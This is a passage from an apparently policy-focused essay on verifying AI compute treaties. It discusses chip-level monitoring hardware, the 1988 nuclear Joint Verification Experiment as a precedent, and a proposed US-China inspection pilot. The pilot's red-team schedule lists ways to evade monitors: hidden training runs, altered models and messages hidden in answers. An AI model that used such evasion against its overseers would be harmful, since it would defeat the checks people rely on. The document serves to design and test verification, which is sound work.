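Military sites are harder to verify, because even their location or computing capacity may be secret. Exempting them, as nuclear safeguards exempt some material for submarines, would be the simplest solution, but it would leave a large gap in AI verification. A military site with 20,000 H100s, running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks.

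A treaty could narrow the gap by capping the number of chips at exempt sites and requiring countries to keep large civilian data centres elsewhere. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. Inspectors could then visit most of a country's chips without going near a military base. They would still need a way to check the cap, and the uncertainty about weapons in the Oxford report suggests that governments would resist giving them one. A pilot can leave out military sites, but a ban on dangerous training runs would soon have to cover them.

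### Older chips and the bill

The chip features most useful for a treaty are also the least mature, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The paper cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure counter for a chip's operations, and that it would then take four years for enough of the new chips to spread. A programme started in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

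The circuits needn't take up much room. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with at most 40,000 transistors. The total would be at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The H100 already has counters that record its operations and data traffic. They could help a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but they are a poor choice for a treaty because their designers meant them for finding faults and didn't protect them against a dishonest owner.

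Older chips would therefore need taps and sensors attached. Harack and colleagues expect a system of separate devices to take a few years, less time than waiting for new chips to replace the old ones. Owners who refused to fit the devices could move to a smaller permitted use or switch their chips off, if the treaty allowed this.

The cost depends greatly on how many chips the rules cover. At the optimistic end of the Board's range, bringing a hardware system to production at scale would cost tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the $3.4 billion cost of 100,000 H100s. If all 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 had cost as much as an H100, fitting every one with a device worth 1% of its price would cost $6.8 billion. Many cost less, so this is a rough upper figure, and Baker and colleagues' limit of thousands of chips would lower the total further by excluding small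 owners.

Funding for the early research is probably a more immediate obstacle. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, could provide it. These funders can pay for prototypes before governments agree on who would pay for inspections.

### Nothing agreed to measure

Verifiers need a rule to check, and nobody has settled on one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) criticizes people who want to "pace" AI for not working out what pacing would require. It could mean a limit on training compute, a delay before a company uses a new model internally, or required safety tests, and verifying each would take different evidence.

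Compute limits are especially awkward without a standard for counting FLOP, because two honest countries could report different totals for the same run. Lifland's categories have a similar problem, because generating attempts for reinforcement learning can look like serving customers. Lifland still thinks verified reports of compute use are necessary for nearly all pacing rules, even those that don't mention compute. A company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips nobody was effectively monitoring.

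That is a good argument for eventually accounting for every large data centre, but not for beginning with a total. Amodo gives examples of simpler claims, such as that certain chips are running only inference, or that a company is serving a particular model that has passed agreed tests. A verifier can confirm or reject these claims without anyone first deciding how to count synthetic data.

Much of the equipment would also be useful for several rules. Baker and colleagues point out that most rules require the verifier to find out which models, data and code someone used. They add that a rule can be perfectly verifiable and still fail to reduce the risk. A pilot could test whether the equipment works and leave governments to debate which rule is worth having.

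### What the 1988 experiment tested

The United States and the Soviet Union used a pilot to overcome a similar problem with nuclear tests. They signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and another in 1976 applying the same limit to peaceful explosions. Neither had entered into force by 1988, mainly because the US government doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

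In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's specialists join its own in measuring the yield of a nuclear explosion at its test site. The American explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and instruments recorded how quickly it got shorter. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the readings give an estimate of the yield. The Soviet government preferred seismic stations, which measure the vibrations from far away and don't require foreigners at the test site.

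The visitors worked at one of their rival's most sensitive sites, examined the rock around the explosion and installed equipment close to the bomb, but they did not see the bomb's design. Cables that close can pick up electrical signals that would reveal something about the design, so the two sides also had to prevent the equipment from recording those signals.

In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification protocols that were a compromise between the methods. The protocols allowed measurements near the bomb for larger tests and the use of seismic stations in the other country. Both treaties entered into force that December, 27 months after the second explosion. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test by then, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so the new procedures got little use.

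*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping progress on arms control. The experiment doesn't explain all of that progress, since relations between the two countries were already improving quickly. But it gave officials actual measurements instead of arguments about whether measurements would work, and it let them find practical problems before their governments depended on the results.

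That part of the experiment carries over well to AI. So does the exchange of roles, because a country that is both host and visitor has a reason to propose access rules it could accept itself. Protecting the bomb's design is also a useful precedent for protecting a model.

The differences are large, though. In 1988 the two countries already had a treaty and a number to check. Any competent team can try to measure the size of an explosion, which can't change after the visitors leave, but a rack of chips can run permitted work during an inspection and forbidden work the next day. Governments owned the nuclear test sites, whereas most AI data centres belong to companies with customers to protect. A successful chip trial would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance with a future treaty than CORRTEX was of an explosion's size.

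### The smallest useful chip trial

A first US-China trial could use one rack of 32 AI chips in each country, at a civilian research site. Each host would use its own chips, which could be ones it already had. Buying all 64 would cost about $2.2 million at the H100's price. The AI dialogue could approve the trial, and each government could appoint a technical agency to run it.

A pilot should check a narrow claim, such as that one rack ran only one named model for six weeks and did no training. It should use a published model and artificial questions, so that there is no secret model or customer data to protect. One option is Qwen3 4B, for which exact replay already works in a prototype.

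The visitors would install a network tap and a current sensor after the host had inspected both devices. Both sides would receive the tap's hashes. The visitors would pick hashes at random, collect the matching records and rerun them at home on their own chips. This would avoid the sealed facility and the need to send restricted American chips into China, though the visitors' measuring equipment might still need an export licence.

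The host should then try to cheat. Before the trial begins, an official who doesn't work for the operator could draw up a secret schedule of 60 violations and give the visitors a hash of it. The violations might include short training runs, a slightly altered model and attempts to hide messages in the answers. Afterwards, the official would reveal the schedule, and the visitors could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

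If the visitors caught all 60, the true miss rate for violations like these would probably be below 5%. False alarms need as much attention. If each rack also did 30 full days of permitted work without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as one every 20 days per rack, or about 156 a day at a site with 100,000 chips. The equipment would need a longer trial before anyone used it at that scale.

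The trial would not test the protection of secret models, find hidden data centres or show that the equipment could monitor a large training run. A second round could add the sealed facility and an unpublished model while keeping the same rack and rules for cheating. Changing one thing at a time would make it easier to tell why something failed.

Even this small trial needs both governments' consent. If China refused, the United States could run it with an ally. An ally might try less hard than China to defeat the equipment, so the organisers should invite an independent red team and publish the attacks that succeed. Baker and colleagues also suggest pilots through voluntary commitments by companies and through work with AI safety institutes.
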